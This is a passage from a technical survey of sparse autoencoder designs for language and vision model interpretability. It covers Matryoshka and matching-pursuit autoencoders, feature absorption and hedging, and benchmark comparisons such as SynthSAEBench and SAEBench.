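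The differences between TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU are small enough that differences in training could explain them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues called JumpReLU a mild improvement, and the ranking of BatchTopK and JumpReLU depended on the model and the measure. Karvonen's short fine-tuning changed delta LM loss by more than the gap between architectures in many of these comparisons. To rank the newer architectures, researchers would have to tune each one equally well, and most published comparisons did not involve that much training.

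It is also hard to tell whether better training produces better latents. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 result in which researchers kept autoencoders' directions close to their random starting values. These scored nearly as well as fully trained autoencoders on several common evaluations, including some that measure how well a description predicts when a latent is active.

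## Matryoshka autoencoders give up some fidelity for more stable features

The methods described so far are all meant to improve reconstruction with the same number of active latents. In late 2024, some researchers instead accepted slightly worse reconstruction to get latents that stay reliable as the dictionary gets wider. Their method, the Matryoshka autoencoder (named after Russian nesting dolls), is mainly meant to prevent feature absorption, in which a general latent stops activating on inputs where a more specific latent has taken over its direction.

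### Why absorption improves the frontier

Take only the female words in a collection of children's stories, so that the general feature "female" is always present. Suppose that a quarter of these words are the name Lily, which adds a specific feature. Each feature has a direction of length 1, and the two directions are perpendicular. Two latents can then reconstruct every word exactly in two different ways:

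| | Active on other female words (75%) | Active on "Lily" (25%) | L0 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | "female" | "female" and "Lily" | 1.25 | 0 |
| Absorption | "female" | "Lily" | 1.00 | 0 |

With absorption, the decoder column of the "Lily" latent points along the sum of the "female" and "Lily" directions. The "female" latent can then be zero on "Lily", because the "Lily" latent already supplies the "female" part. An ordinary encoder can produce this pattern if the encoder direction of the "female" latent is the "female" direction minus the "Lily" direction. The pre-activation of the "female" latent is then 1 on other female words and 0 on "Lily".

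Absorption cuts L0 by 20% here without loss of fidelity, so a comparison on the frontier favors it. An L1 penalty also favors it because, with decoder columns of length 1, the activations add up to about 1.10 per word with absorption and 1.25 with separate latents.

Nabeshima (2024) points out in *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that representing a general feature and a specific one together takes one active latent with absorption and two without. Any method that removes absorption will therefore probably have a worse sparsity–fidelity frontier.

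Absorption causes problems when someone uses the latents. A researcher who reads the text that activates the "female" latent would probably conclude that it represents female words, but using it to detect or remove that feature would miss every "Lily". Nabeshima found this case in a four-layer language model trained on simple children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one latent was active on "she", "her", "girl" and female names. In a dictionary of 1,000, the matching latent was often inactive on "Lily" and "Sue", which had their own latents. In an ordinary dictionary of 25,000, the closest match was active only on variants of "she".

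The problem gets worse with width because a wider dictionary has more latents available for special cases. Sparsity also favors merging features that are independent of each other. Representing a red triangle takes two active latents if "red" and "triangle" are separate, but only one if a single latent stands for "red triangle".

### Prefixes that must work alone

A Matryoshka autoencoder puts its latents in a fixed order and trains several nested dictionaries at once. Each nested dictionary is a prefix, meaning the first $m$ latents, and has to reconstruct the input without the rest:

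$$\hat{x}_m = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m\rVert_2^2$$

$\mathcal{M}$ is the set of prefix lengths and always includes the full width. Researchers enforce sparsity with a penalty or a rule such as BatchTopK, and usually add the auxiliary loss for dead latents.

Suppose the prefixes in the example are the "female" latent alone and both latents together. With separate latents, the first prefix lacks the "Lily" part, so the squared error on "Lily" is 1 and the loss averaged over all words is 0.25. With absorption, the "female" latent is zero on "Lily", so the first prefix lacks both parts, the error on "Lily" is 2, and the average loss is 0.50. Training therefore favors separate latents. Absorption still uses 0.25 fewer active latents per word on average, so a strong enough sparsity penalty could bring it back.

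Early latents take part in every reconstruction, which favors features useful on many inputs. Later latents only have to add what the earlier ones leave out.

Two groups developed the method independently at about the same time and then wrote a joint paper, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, which appeared that March. The main experiments differ from Nabeshima's original ones in several ways:

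| | Nabeshima | Bussmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prefixes | The full dictionary and 9 random lengths, drawn anew for each batch | 5 fixed lengths: 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 |
| Sparsity | Logarithmic penalty | BatchTopK over the full dictionary |
| Language model | Four layers, trained on children's stories | Gemma 2 2B |
| Width | About 25,000 | 65,536 |
| Training tokens | 100 million | 500 million |

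With fixed prefixes, two latents in the same group always appear together, so no term in the loss discourages absorption between them. A random prefix can end between any two latents, although it rarely separates close neighbors. But when Bussmann and colleagues compared the two versions on dictionaries with about 16,000 latents, random prefixes gave similar or slightly worse results.

Nabeshima's version originally also re-sorted the latents at every batch by how much they contributed to the reconstruction. Later checks suggested that skipping this step gave slightly better fidelity.

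### A small loss of fidelity and much less absorption

Bussmann and colleagues trained on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. As baselines they used six existing designs from the SAEBench benchmark, and they matched the order of the training data and the training settings. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 70% | 72% |
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
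| Latents needed to identify a first letter | 1 | 3 |

FVU is 0.30 instead of 0.28, about 7% higher. If FVU were proportional to $\text{L0}^{-0.3}$, as in the invented frontiers of the opening section, making up the difference would take about a quarter more active latents. The real slope may be different, and the percentages are rounded.

The language model's loss worsened less, and at higher L0 it was about the same with Matryoshka and BatchTopK reconstructions. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that Matryoshka latents may better capture what the language model uses. Matching BatchTopK's loss requires enough training, because a gap remained in their shorter runs of 200 million tokens.

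Nabeshima had also found that Matryoshka autoencoders have a slightly higher FVU at equal L0, often comparable to that of an ordinary autoencoder 0.4 times as wide.

The absorption rate comes from a spelling test. The researchers train a simple classifier on the language model's activations to detect, for example, whether a token starts with E. They then find the latents that match this classifier and count how often those latents fail to activate on such a token while a latent for the particular word activates instead. First letters are convenient because the right answer is always known, but they are only one kind of general feature. The test also measures the same fault that Matryoshka autoencoders were designed to remove.

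The other tests are less closely tied to absorption, and the paper shows most of their results only as curves:

- **Sparse probing** uses the latent most relevant to a property, such as a text's sentiment or programming language, to classify texts. Over 35 such tasks, Matryoshka autoencoders did better than BatchTopK at every L0.
- **Spurious correlation removal** starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for example data in which all the nurses are women. The researchers switch off the latents for gender and check whether the classifier gets better at identifying the profession.
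- **Targeted probe perturbation** switches off the latents for one class and checks that only the classifier for that class gets worse.

Matryoshka autoencoders clearly beat all six alternatives on the two removal tests. For a researcher who wants to edit a single concept in a model, these results matter more than the absorption rate.

Matryoshka latents also had less in common with one another. Bussmann and colleagues trained a second, smaller autoencoder on the decoder columns, with an average of 4 active latents per column. Such an autoencoder explains more of the variance when many columns are combinations of a few shared parts, such as "female" in every female name. For dictionaries of 36,864 latents, it explained 55% of the variance in the BatchTopK columns and 42% in the Matryoshka columns. Automated interpretability scores for single latents were about equal for the two designs.

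The researchers then compared dictionary widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000. Matryoshka autoencoders improved or stayed stable on almost all the measures as they got wider, while the other designs often got worse. This is probably the best argument for the method, because width improves the frontier so much. With the other designs, widening the dictionary for better fidelity may make the latents less reliable.

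Matryoshka autoencoders did not show this advantage on the chess model from the p-annealing experiments. They recovered the board state about as well as other designs at low L0, and slightly less well at an L0 of 150 or more. Bussmann and colleagues note that 150 active latents is a large number for activations with only 512 dimensions.

A trained Matryoshka dictionary can serve as several smaller ones, since each prefix works alone. The first 2,304 latents of the 36,864-latent dictionary supply about 22 of its 32 active latents per token. However, each prefix explained less variance than a BatchTopK autoencoder trained separately at the same width and L0. One could instead prune an ordinary dictionary to its most important latents. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, found that importance in such dictionaries follows a power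 law, so a few latents matter far more than most.

### A different kind of nesting for CLIP

*Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that a Matryoshka autoencoder has a better frontier than its competitors on CLIP, a model that represents images and text as vectors in a common space. This seems to contradict the results on Gemma, but this autoencoder nests levels of sparsity instead of prefixes of the dictionary. Like HierarchicalTopK, it reconstructs each input with several different numbers of the strongest latents, and any latent in the dictionary can be selected at any level.

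The two kinds of nesting have opposite effects on absorption. This table gives the loss for the "Lily" example under each:

| Loss | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with both latents available | 0 | 0 |
| Dictionary prefixes of 1 and 2 latents | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Sparsity levels of 1 and 2 active latents | 0.25 | 0 |

When only one latent may be active, an absorbing latent can represent both parts of "Lily", but separate latents can't. Nesting sparsity levels therefore favors absorption in this example, whereas nesting prefixes discourages it. The CLIP method can improve the frontier because it keeps absorption, which Bussmann and colleagues gave up some fidelity to remove.

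The better frontier on CLIP is also relative to ReLU and TopK autoencoders, while the loss of fidelity on Gemma is relative to BatchTopK. The CLIP autoencoder was much less sparse than those for Gemma, reaching an FVU below 0.1 with about 80% of its latents at zero. If 20% of latents were active in a dictionary five times as wide as the activations, there would be as many active latents as dimensions.

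### Settings chosen by hand

Training a Matryoshka autoencoder with five prefixes took about 50% longer than training an ordinary autoencoder. Bussmann and colleagues matched the amount of data but not the computation, so a BatchTopK autoencoder given the extra time might have had a slightly larger lead in fidelity. It would probably not have closed the gap in absorption, which tends to increase with width.

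The researcher must also choose the number of prefixes, their lengths and their weights in the loss. Bussmann and colleagues varied these choices in dictionaries of 65,536 latents, trained on 200 million tokens:

| Change from five equally weighted prefixes | What improved | What got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Weights proportional to the number of latents each prefix adds | Language model loss | Absorption, spurious correlation removal |
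| Three prefixes | Language model loss | Absorption, spurious correlation removal |
| Ten prefixes | Absorption, slightly | Language model loss, automated interpretability |
| Later groups can't influence how earlier ones train | Absorption, at low L0 | Language model loss, probing, spurious correlation removal |

The first three changes trade fidelity against absorption. An ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder, which has a single prefix, is the extreme case. Five prefixes gave a reasonable compromise on one layer of one model, but other models may need a different number.

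### General latents that lean towards specific ones

The method assumes that a small dictionary learns clean general features. A commenter on Nabeshima's post tested this assumption by training a single-latent autoencoder on data with one general feature and two specific ones that appeared only alongside it. The latent learned the general feature mixed with some of each specific feature.

The "Lily" example shows why. When only the first latent, "female", is available, turning its column slightly towards the "Lily" direction lowers the error on "Lily" by more than it raises the error on other words. With prefixes of one and two latents, a turn of about 9 degrees minimises the loss, reducing it from 0.25 to 0.21. The "female" latent is then about 16% more active on "Lily" than on other female words, and the column of the "Lily" latent points slightly away from "female" to cancel the excess.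 Nabeshima and the commenters saw both effects in their toy models, and including every possible prefix in every batch did not remove the mixing.

Researchers call this problem feature hedging. The forum post *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, which accompanied a public release of such autoencoders, warns that hedging may spoil some of the latents that absorption would otherwise have damaged. It gives the example of a latent that activated very noisily on prepositions and some conjunctions. The size of the problem in language models is unknown because nobody has a list of their true features to compare with. In the "female" example, hedging harms detection less than absorption does, because it makes the latent's activations somewhat inaccurate, whereas absorption makes the latent miss "Lily" entirely.

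Absorption can also survive when the specific feature is much stronger than the general one. In an example from another comment, a general feature has a magnitude of 2 on 30% of inputs, and a specific feature has a magnitude of 10 on half of those. Leaving out the general feature adds 0.3 × 2², or 1.2, to the average squared error, and leaving out the specific one adds 0.15 × 10², or 15. An early prefix would therefore learn the specific feature first, and that latent could absorb the general one.

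### Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind adopted Matryoshka training for *Gemma Scope 2*, the successor to Gemma Scope (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). It includes autoencoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. These JumpReLU autoencoders have up to about a million latents. They are trained with the Matryoshka loss and a penalty on departures from a target L0, so Matryoshka training does not depend on BatchTopK.

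McDougall and colleagues also used the ordering of the latents to initialize the release's multi-layer autoencoders, which take a lot of compute to train from scratch. They built the starting weights from prefixes of the single-layer dictionaries. Prefixes from different layers often contained nearly the same latents, so the researchers skipped any latent that was too similar to one already taken from an earlier layer.

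*Gemma Scope 2* also penalizes latents that are active too often, and an aggressive version of the penalty eliminated every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. In 2024, the JumpReLU researchers expected that such a change was possible but might worsen the frontier. *Gemma Scope 2* does not report how much the penalty reduces fidelity. The penalty may also work against the Matryoshka loss, which favors early latents that are active on many tokens.

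The release provides no new evidence that Matryoshka training works, because the paper has no comparison with autoencoders trained without it. In its announcement that December, Google DeepMind (2025) credited the technique with helping autoencoders detect more useful concepts. The technical paper, however, lists as an open problem whether Matryoshka autoencoders help with feature splitting, in which a general feature breaks up into several specific latents.

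### Reusing a core of latents

Nested prefixes do not ensure that two training runs find the same latents. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for a small core of latents that stay useful when everything else is retrained. They started from a public Matryoshka autoencoder for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents, and repeated this cycle:

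1. Score each latent in the smallest prefix by its influence on the language model's next-token loss. On each token, the score is the latent's activation multiplied by the slope of that loss along the latent's decoder direction, ignoring the sign. The 99th percentile over tokens gives the latent's final score.
2. Keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score.
3. Train a new autoencoder that includes this set in every prefix. Freeze the encoder directions of the set and start all other weights afresh.

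Of the latents selected in the sixth cycle, 197 were selected again in the seventh. A control experiment suggests that the encoder directions of these latents are useful. When the researchers froze 197 random encoder directions instead, training drove the activity of those latents towards zero, while the selected latents stayed active.

The researchers then trained new autoencoders around this core at six sparsity levels. These had less absorption than ordinary Matryoshka autoencoders and scored better on RAVEL, which tests whether latents separate related facts, such as a city's country and its continent. But automated interpretability dropped sharply at the lowest L0.

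In the main experiments, the core's active latents did not count towards the limit of $k$. Martin-Linares and Ling therefore also trained versions in which the core counts towards the limit, and these showed similar trends.

The method guarantees part of the gain in consistency, because every new autoencoder receives the same frozen encoder directions. Their biases and decoder columns can still change during retraining, so a core latent may activate at a different threshold or add something different to the reconstruction. Finding the core took seven full training runs, though later autoencoders can reuse it without repeating them.

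## Matching-pursuit autoencoders choose latents one at a time

Matryoshka training changes what the latents learn but keeps the usual encoder, which scores every latent with one matrix multiplication and then selects the active ones. Each score depends only on the input, not on which other latents are active. If two latents have overlapping directions, both can score highly because of the same part of the input, and the decoder then adds that part twice.

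In *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), Costa, Fel and colleagues replaced this one-step encoder with matching pursuit, an algorithm that Mallat and Zhang published in 1993 for decomposing signals. It chooses one latent, subtracts that latent's contribution, and scores all the latents again on what remains. The resulting autoencoder, MP-SAE, reconstructs activations better than earlier designs at the same L0. Later tests on a language model and on synthetic data suggest that its latents are less useful.

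### What a one-step encoder misses

Take three latents and the input $x = (1, 0.5)$, which is $d_1 + 0.5\,d_3$. The encoder is tied, meaning that it scores each latent by the inner product of the input with the latent's decoder direction:

| Direction | Correct activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| $d_1 = (1, 0)$ | 1 | 1.0 |
| $d_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$ | 0 | 1.1 |
| $d_3 = (0, 1)$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The input contains none of $d_2$, but $d_2$ has the highest score because it overlaps with both other directions. A TopK autoencoder with $k = 2$ keeps $d_2$ and $d_1$ and reconstructs the input as (1.88, 0.66), with a squared error of 0.80.

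A learned encoder can partly compensate for this. Lowering the bias of the $d_2$ latent by 0.7 reduces its score to 0.4, so the top two become $d_1$ and $d_3$, with the correct activations. But the bias applies to every input, so if the input is $d_2$ itself, the scores are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, and the $d_2$ latent stays inactive.

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* that an autoencoder that chooses its latents in one step is guaranteed to find the right ones only when the dictionary's directions are nearly perpendicular. They argue that one-step autoencoders therefore tend to learn such dictionaries, even when the features in the data overlap.

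Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, measured how much a one-step encoder loses. They built synthetic activations with 768 dimensions from known directions, about 60 of them active at a time, and trained TopK autoencoders on them. They then froze each dictionary and searched for the best activations for each input separately, still with 60 active latents:

| True directions | Variance explained by the encoder | Variance explained after the search | Correlation with true activations, encoder | Correlation with true activations, after the search |
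|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 81.2% | 92.0% | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 6,144 | 64.6% | 69.9% | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 12,288 | 40.0% | 42.3% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

With 3,072 true directions, the autoencoder learned the dictionary almost perfectly, and the encoder caused more than half of its error. With 12,288, it learned the wrong dictionary, so a better search made little difference. A better encoder can therefore help a lot, but only if training also finds the right dictionary.

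### The algorithm

Matching pursuit keeps track of the remainder $r$, the part of the input that it has not yet reconstructed. It starts with $r = x - b_{\text{dec}}$ and repeats three operations:

$$j = \arg\max_i\; d_i \cdot r, \qquad z = d_j \cdot r, \qquad r \leftarrow r - z\,d_j$$

At each step, the algorithm finds the direction that best matches the remainder, computes how much of that direction the remainder contains ($z$), and subtracts that amount. Because it may choose the same latent more than once, a latent's activation is the sum of its values of $z$.

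In the example, two steps give:

| Step | Scores of $d_1$, $d_2$, $d_3$ | Choice | Remainder | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0, 1.1, 0.5 | $d_2$ | (0.12, −0.16) | 0.040 |
| 2 | 0.12, 0, −0.16 | $d_1$ | (0, −0.16) | 0.026 |

The error is about a thirtieth of the 0.80 that the parallel choice left, but the algorithm still misses the true pair, $d_1$ and $d_3$, because it takes the best single direction first and never reverses a choice.

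The search that researchers used to test gated dictionaries also adds one direction at a time, but it readjusts all the earlier activations after each step. Here, readjusting would give $0.33\,d_1 + 0.83\,d_2$, which reconstructs the input exactly. So even zero error doesn't show that the autoencoder has found the right latents.

Some versions choose the direction with the largest score in absolute value and allow negative activations. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) does this on a model's joint representations of images and text. Under this rule, the second step in the example would choose $d_3$ with an activation of −0.16. This would lower the error to 0.014, even though the input contains +0.5 of $d_3$.

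When the directions have length 1, each step lowers the squared error by $z^2$, so an extra step never makes the reconstruction worse. Mallat and Zhang also proved that the error eventually reaches the lowest value the dictionary allows. Their proof relies on choosing the score with the largest absolute value, whereas MP-SAE chooses the largest signed score and can stall. After two steps in the example, the scores are 0, −0.10 and −0.16, so a third step changes nothing. Stalling should be rare in a wide dictionary, where some direction usually has a positive score.

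MP-SAE uses these steps as its encoder, and training minimizes squared error by backpropagating through them. The model scores latents with the decoder directions, so it has no encoder matrix and about half the parameters of an ordinary autoencoder of the same width. The researcher either fixes the number of steps, which works like $k$ in TopK, or has the encoder stop when the remainder is small enough.

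### Results on images

Costa and colleagues first compared MP-SAE with ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, decomposing the images themselves rather than a model's activations. With 1,000 latents, MP-SAE had the best reconstruction at every sparsity level. With 10 active latents, its reconstruction kept improving as the dictionary got wider, while that of the other designs levelled off.

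The latents that MP-SAE chose early tended to look like whole digits and had large activations. Later ones looked like single pen strokes and corrected the details. The researchers saw this order as a hint that the features form a hierarchy, from general to specific.

The larger test, in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, used the final layers of four vision models (SigLIP, DINOv2, CLIP and ViT). The dictionaries had 25 times as many latents as the activations had dimensions, and training made 50 passes over ImageNet's 1.3 million images. MP-SAE explained more variance than the existing designs at comparable L0 on all four models. The paper plots this gain as curves, with one trained autoencoder per setting. Part of the gain may come from dead latents in the other autoencoders, because the researchers used only a small nudge to revive inactive latents, not Gao and colleagues' auxiliary loss.

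On DINOv2, MP-SAE's reconstruction error kept falling as more latents were activated after training. TopK's error could rise once the number of active latents exceeded the $k$ used in training, and the error of ReLU autoencoders levelled off once they had used all the latents they normally activate. MP-SAE therefore lets a researcher choose L0 after training, without the special losses of Multi-TopK or HierarchicalTopK.

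MP-SAE's dictionaries contained more overlapping directions than those of the other designs. But the latents it activated together on any one input overlapped less, because the algorithm subtracts each chosen direction before choosing the next, which leaves little for a near-copy to match.

Costa and colleagues also trained autoencoders on representations of images and captions from CLIP and similar models. Most latents in the standard designs were active mainly on one or the other, while many MP-SAE latents were active on both. They suggest that the first steps remove what is specific to images or to text, so later steps can pick out what the two share, but they did not test this explanation separately.

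### A small hierarchy with known features

The researchers designed MP-SAE partly for hierarchical features, such as "female" and "Lily" in the earlier example. They expected a general feature and its specific versions to have perpendicular directions, while features at the same level could overlap. Matching pursuit works well here because subtracting the general feature leaves the specific one unchanged.

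They tested the idea on 20 synthetic features in 20 dimensions. Eleven were general features, and three of these had three specific features each, which could be active only when their general feature was. The researchers then increased the overlap between features at the same level:

- At overlaps of 0 and 0.3, MP-SAE recovered every direction and activation. ReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders showed feature absorption. Matryoshka autoencoders avoided it in some runs, but gave specific features of the same general feature a negative overlap that the true ones lacked.
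- At 0.6, MP-SAE recovered only some of the overlaps but kept the levels separate.
- At 0.9, all the designs did badly. MP-SAE still kept general and specific features apart, but it no longer represented the specific ones correctly.

This test favored MP-SAE in two ways. Twenty features fit into 20 dimensions without superposition, so features at different levels did not interfere. The researchers also held the other autoencoders to the true L0 of 1.36, while MP-SAE kept adding latents until the remainder was nearly zero or it stopped finding new ones. MP-SAE therefore gained nothing by using absorption to reduce the number of active latents.

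A limit on the number of steps changes this. Suppose the dictionary has one latent for "female" and another whose direction is the sum of "female" and "Lily", scaled to length 1. On "Lily", the combined latent scores 1.41 and the "female" latent scores 1. Matching pursuit takes the combined latent first, which leaves nothing to reconstruct, so the "female" latent stays inactive. On other female words, the "female" latent scores 1 and the combined one 0.71, so the "female" latent is active. This pattern, in which a general latent is inactive where a more specific one covers its feature, is called feature absorption. An ordinary encoder has to learn it, but matching pursuit produces it automatically once the combined direction is in the dictionary.

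### Results on language models

*From Flat to Hierarchical* includes only a preliminary test on language, using a small four-layer transformer trained on children's stories. The autoencoders had four times as many latents as dimensions and an L0 of 100, which is probably not very sparse for such a small model. As on images, MP-SAE's error kept falling when it ran for more steps than in training, but only if it had been trained long enough. The latents MP-SAE activated again overlapped less with one another than those activated by the ReLU and TopK autoencoders.

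Researchers had also applied matching pursuit to much larger language models without training an autoencoder. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) builds a dictionary out of stored activations, adding the ones that matching pursuit approximates worst using the existing entries. This takes about 1% of the time and data needed for a sparse autoencoder, so one consumer graphics card was enough to build dictionaries for models with up to 405 billion parameters. The reconstructions were usually somewhat worse than those of sparse autoencoders, so the method does not improve the frontier.

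The main comparison of MP-SAE with other designs on a language model is a forum post by Chanin (2025), *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*. Chanin trained MP-SAE, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 32,000 latents and 300 million tokens. They had an L0 of about 85 or 265, and Chanin compared only autoencoders with similar L0:

| Test | Result for MP-SAE |
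|---|---|
| Variance explained | Better than BatchTopK and Matryoshka |
| Classifying texts with 1 or 16 latents, on over 140 datasets | Clearly worse than both |
| Feature absorption | Much worse than both |
| Dead latents | None, without an auxiliary loss |

The gain in reconstruction carries over from vision models to this language model, but the expected benefit for hierarchical features does not. Chanin suggests that MP-SAE may reconstruct better partly through absorption, and the "Lily" example shows how this could happen. Chanin also warns that the comparison was not rigorous. It covers one layer of one model, and the two tests that involve switching off latents were too slow to run.

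Chanin did not force the decoder directions to keep a length of 1, and in the sparser autoencoders they became shorter, for reasons that remain unexplained. A direction of length 0.9 removes only 81% of the matching part of the remainder, so these autoencoders underestimated activations. The shortening may help protect against chance overlaps, or it may just lower the error without finding better latents.

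### The cost of choosing in sequence

Each step of matching pursuit scores the whole dictionary again, so one step takes as much computation as an ordinary encoder uses to encode the entire input. With about 32,000 latents and Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, each step takes about 75 million multiplications. At 85 steps, the total is over 6 billion per token, compared with 2 to 3 billion for running the language model itself.

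The steps also have to run one after another, which uses graphics processors inefficiently. Chanin trained a comparable ordinary autoencoder in about 2 hours. On the same hardware, MP-SAE took about a day with a cap on the number of steps, and could take more than 100 hours without one. A version that always ran 85 steps trained more than three times as fast as the capped version and reconstructed slightly better, so Chanin recommends a fixed number of steps.

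Because sequential selection is slow and has not improved classification or absorption, parallel designs remain attractive. *Shaped SAEs* (Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) applies the first step of matching pursuit to all latents at once. Before scoring, a learned linear map reshapes the activations to make this single step more reliable. The encoder can choose two latents that explain the same part of the input, but it needs only one pass over the dictionary.

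### SynthSAEBench

A language model has no list of true features, so the Gemma test can't show what MP-SAE's latents have learned. *SynthSAEBench*, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso released in February 2026, provides synthetic activations for this purpose. Its standard dataset has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with these properties:

- **Superposition.** The directions are random and then adjusted to reduce overlap. On average, a feature's largest cosine similarity with any other feature is about 0.15.
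- **Frequency.** A few features are active on a large share of inputs and most are rare. About 34 are active at a time.
- **Hierarchy.** Two-thirds of the features belong to trees, in which a specific feature can be active only when the general one above it is. At most one of the specific features directly below the same general feature is active at once.
- **Correlation.** Some features tend to be active together even if they don't belong to the same tree.

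Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders with only 4,096 latents, because a language model probably has more features than any dictionary has latents. They used 200 million inputs, L0 values from 15 to 45, and five random seeds per setting. One score measures how closely the decoder directions match the true ones. Another is the F1 score of each latent as a detector for its closest feature.

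MP-SAE explained the most variance but did poorly on both measures of recovery. Matryoshka autoencoders reconstructed poorly but matched the true directions best, with an F1 of up to 0.88. BatchTopK and JumpReLU were close to each other on all three measures. For most designs, the difference between seeds was too small to see, so these rankings are not due to chance in training.

The rankings of Matryoshka and MP-SAE also stayed the same when the researchers changed the strength of the correlations or made the hierarchy deeper. Among the other designs, plain L1 autoencoders were an exception. They matched the true directions best when each feature's strength varied widely, which the researchers could not explain.

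### Fitting the overlap between features

To find out why MP-SAE reconstructs so well, *SynthSAEBench* kept the number of features at 16,384 and varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. Fewer dimensions mean more overlap between features. With every autoencoder at an L0 of 25, more overlap reduced the variance explained by the other designs, as expected, but increased it for MP-SAE. MP-SAE also recovered the true features less well as overlap grew. The paper concludes that MP-SAE overfits to the overlap, using latents that reduce the reconstruction error without corresponding to features in the input.

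A rough calculation shows how matching pursuit can reduce reconstruction error by choosing latents that correspond to nothing in the input. An autoencoder with 4,096 latents can't represent every feature, so something always remains after it has subtracted the features it can represent. Suppose this remainder points in a random direction. The best match among 4,096 random directions removes about 5% of the remainder's squared length in 256 dimensions and less than 1% in 1,536 dimensions. Ten such steps would remove about 40% and 8%, respectively. A one-step encoder is less able to reduce error this way because it scores latents on the whole input, and the remainder is only a small part of that input.

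### How far the synthetic data resemble real activations

The benchmark's activations have about the same average length as those in one layer of Pythia-160M. Nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they correlate, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to choose these values. They estimate that the benchmark's features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. Models with more dimensions would have less overlap, which should give MP-SAE less opportunity to overfit.

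The benchmark also represents every feature as a single direction. A simple classifier trained on the true labels detects the features with an average F1 of 0.97, so a linear encoder has almost all the information it needs. Costa and colleagues wanted MP-SAE to find features that a linear encoder can't read, and the benchmark contains none. It does contain hierarchies whose general and specific features are nearly perpendicular, but MP-SAE did not recover these well either.

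*SynthSAEBench* presents its data as a minimum test, arguing that a design that fails when its assumptions hold is unlikely to work on a real model. This argument is weaker for MP-SAE, which rests on different assumptions. The Gemma experiment makes the negative result more credible because it also showed good reconstruction but poor latents. However, the two studies share an author, so independent confirmation would be valuable. Costa and colleagues said that they did not intend MP-SAE as a superior design, and warned that it may suit some features poorly, including those without a hierarchy.

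### Between one step and many

An encoder might correct some of the errors of a single step without going as far as matching pursuit. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Chanin (2026) had Anthropic's Claude search for changes that raised scores on the synthetic benchmark. Combining several changes raised a Matryoshka autoencoder's F1 from 0.88 to 0.97, about the level of the trained classifiers, and its match with the true directions from 0.78 to 0.84. The match probably could not have risen much further, since a decoder of the same width trained on the true activations reached only 0.87.

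One of the changes adapts LISTA, a method from 2010. It runs the ordinary encoder, computes the remaining error, passes that error through the encoder, and uses the result to adjust the scores. In the opening example, one round with a step size of 0.3 lowers the activation of $d_1$ from 1 to 0.74 and that of $d_2$ from 1.1 to 0.86. The squared error falls from 0.80 to 0.18, although the active latents are still the wrong pair.

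With more than three rounds, the autoencoder explained more variance but matched the true features less closely, as MP-SAE did. Chanin has not been able to confirm the gain on language models. A step size of 0.3 seemed to break training there, and the effect of smaller step sizes was hard to distinguish from noise. Chanin also suspects that Claude tuned the method too closely to this dataset.

Choi and colleagues reached a different conclusion about thorough searches. Their method, ConSDL, has no encoder and searches for each input's best activations throughout training. It then corrects the shrinkage from its L1 penalty and penalizes similar directions that are active together. In 16 synthetic settings, it recovered the directions and activations almost perfectly, including where existing designs did badly.

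These settings were easier than *SynthSAEBench* in that the features were independent and had no hierarchy. The dictionaries also appear to have had room for every true feature, so a thorough search would have much less to overfit. On real activations from two vision and two language models, Choi and colleagues could test only whether separate training runs agreed. Agreement on directions was 17.6% higher than the average of six other designs, including MP-SAE, and agreement on activations was 35.9% higher. Agreement between runs accompanied correct recovery in the synthetic tests, but runs can agree on a wrong answer.

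## How comparisons came to be reported in a common form

Most of the studies described so far chose their own language model, dictionary width and amount of training, so their curves can't be compared directly. In March 2025, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues released *SAEBench*, a benchmark with over 200 autoencoders of seven designs, which they had trained on the same data with the same settings. The tables below compare it with the main earlier studies and with the MP-SAE study. All of these studies measured sparsity by L0.

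| Study | Model and site | Width | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, L1 | One-layer transformer, MLP activations | 512 to 131,072 | 8 billion tokens |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues, Gated | GELU-1L, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, several sites | 131,072 (baselines 196,608) | 1.2 to 1.6 billion tokens |
| Gao and colleagues, TopK | GPT-2 small, residual stream, layer 8 | 131,072 | 6 or 8 epochs of 6.4 billion tokens |
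| Rajamanoharan and colleagues, JumpReLU | Gemma 2 9B, three sites at layers 9, 20 and 31 | About 131,000 | 8 billion tokens |
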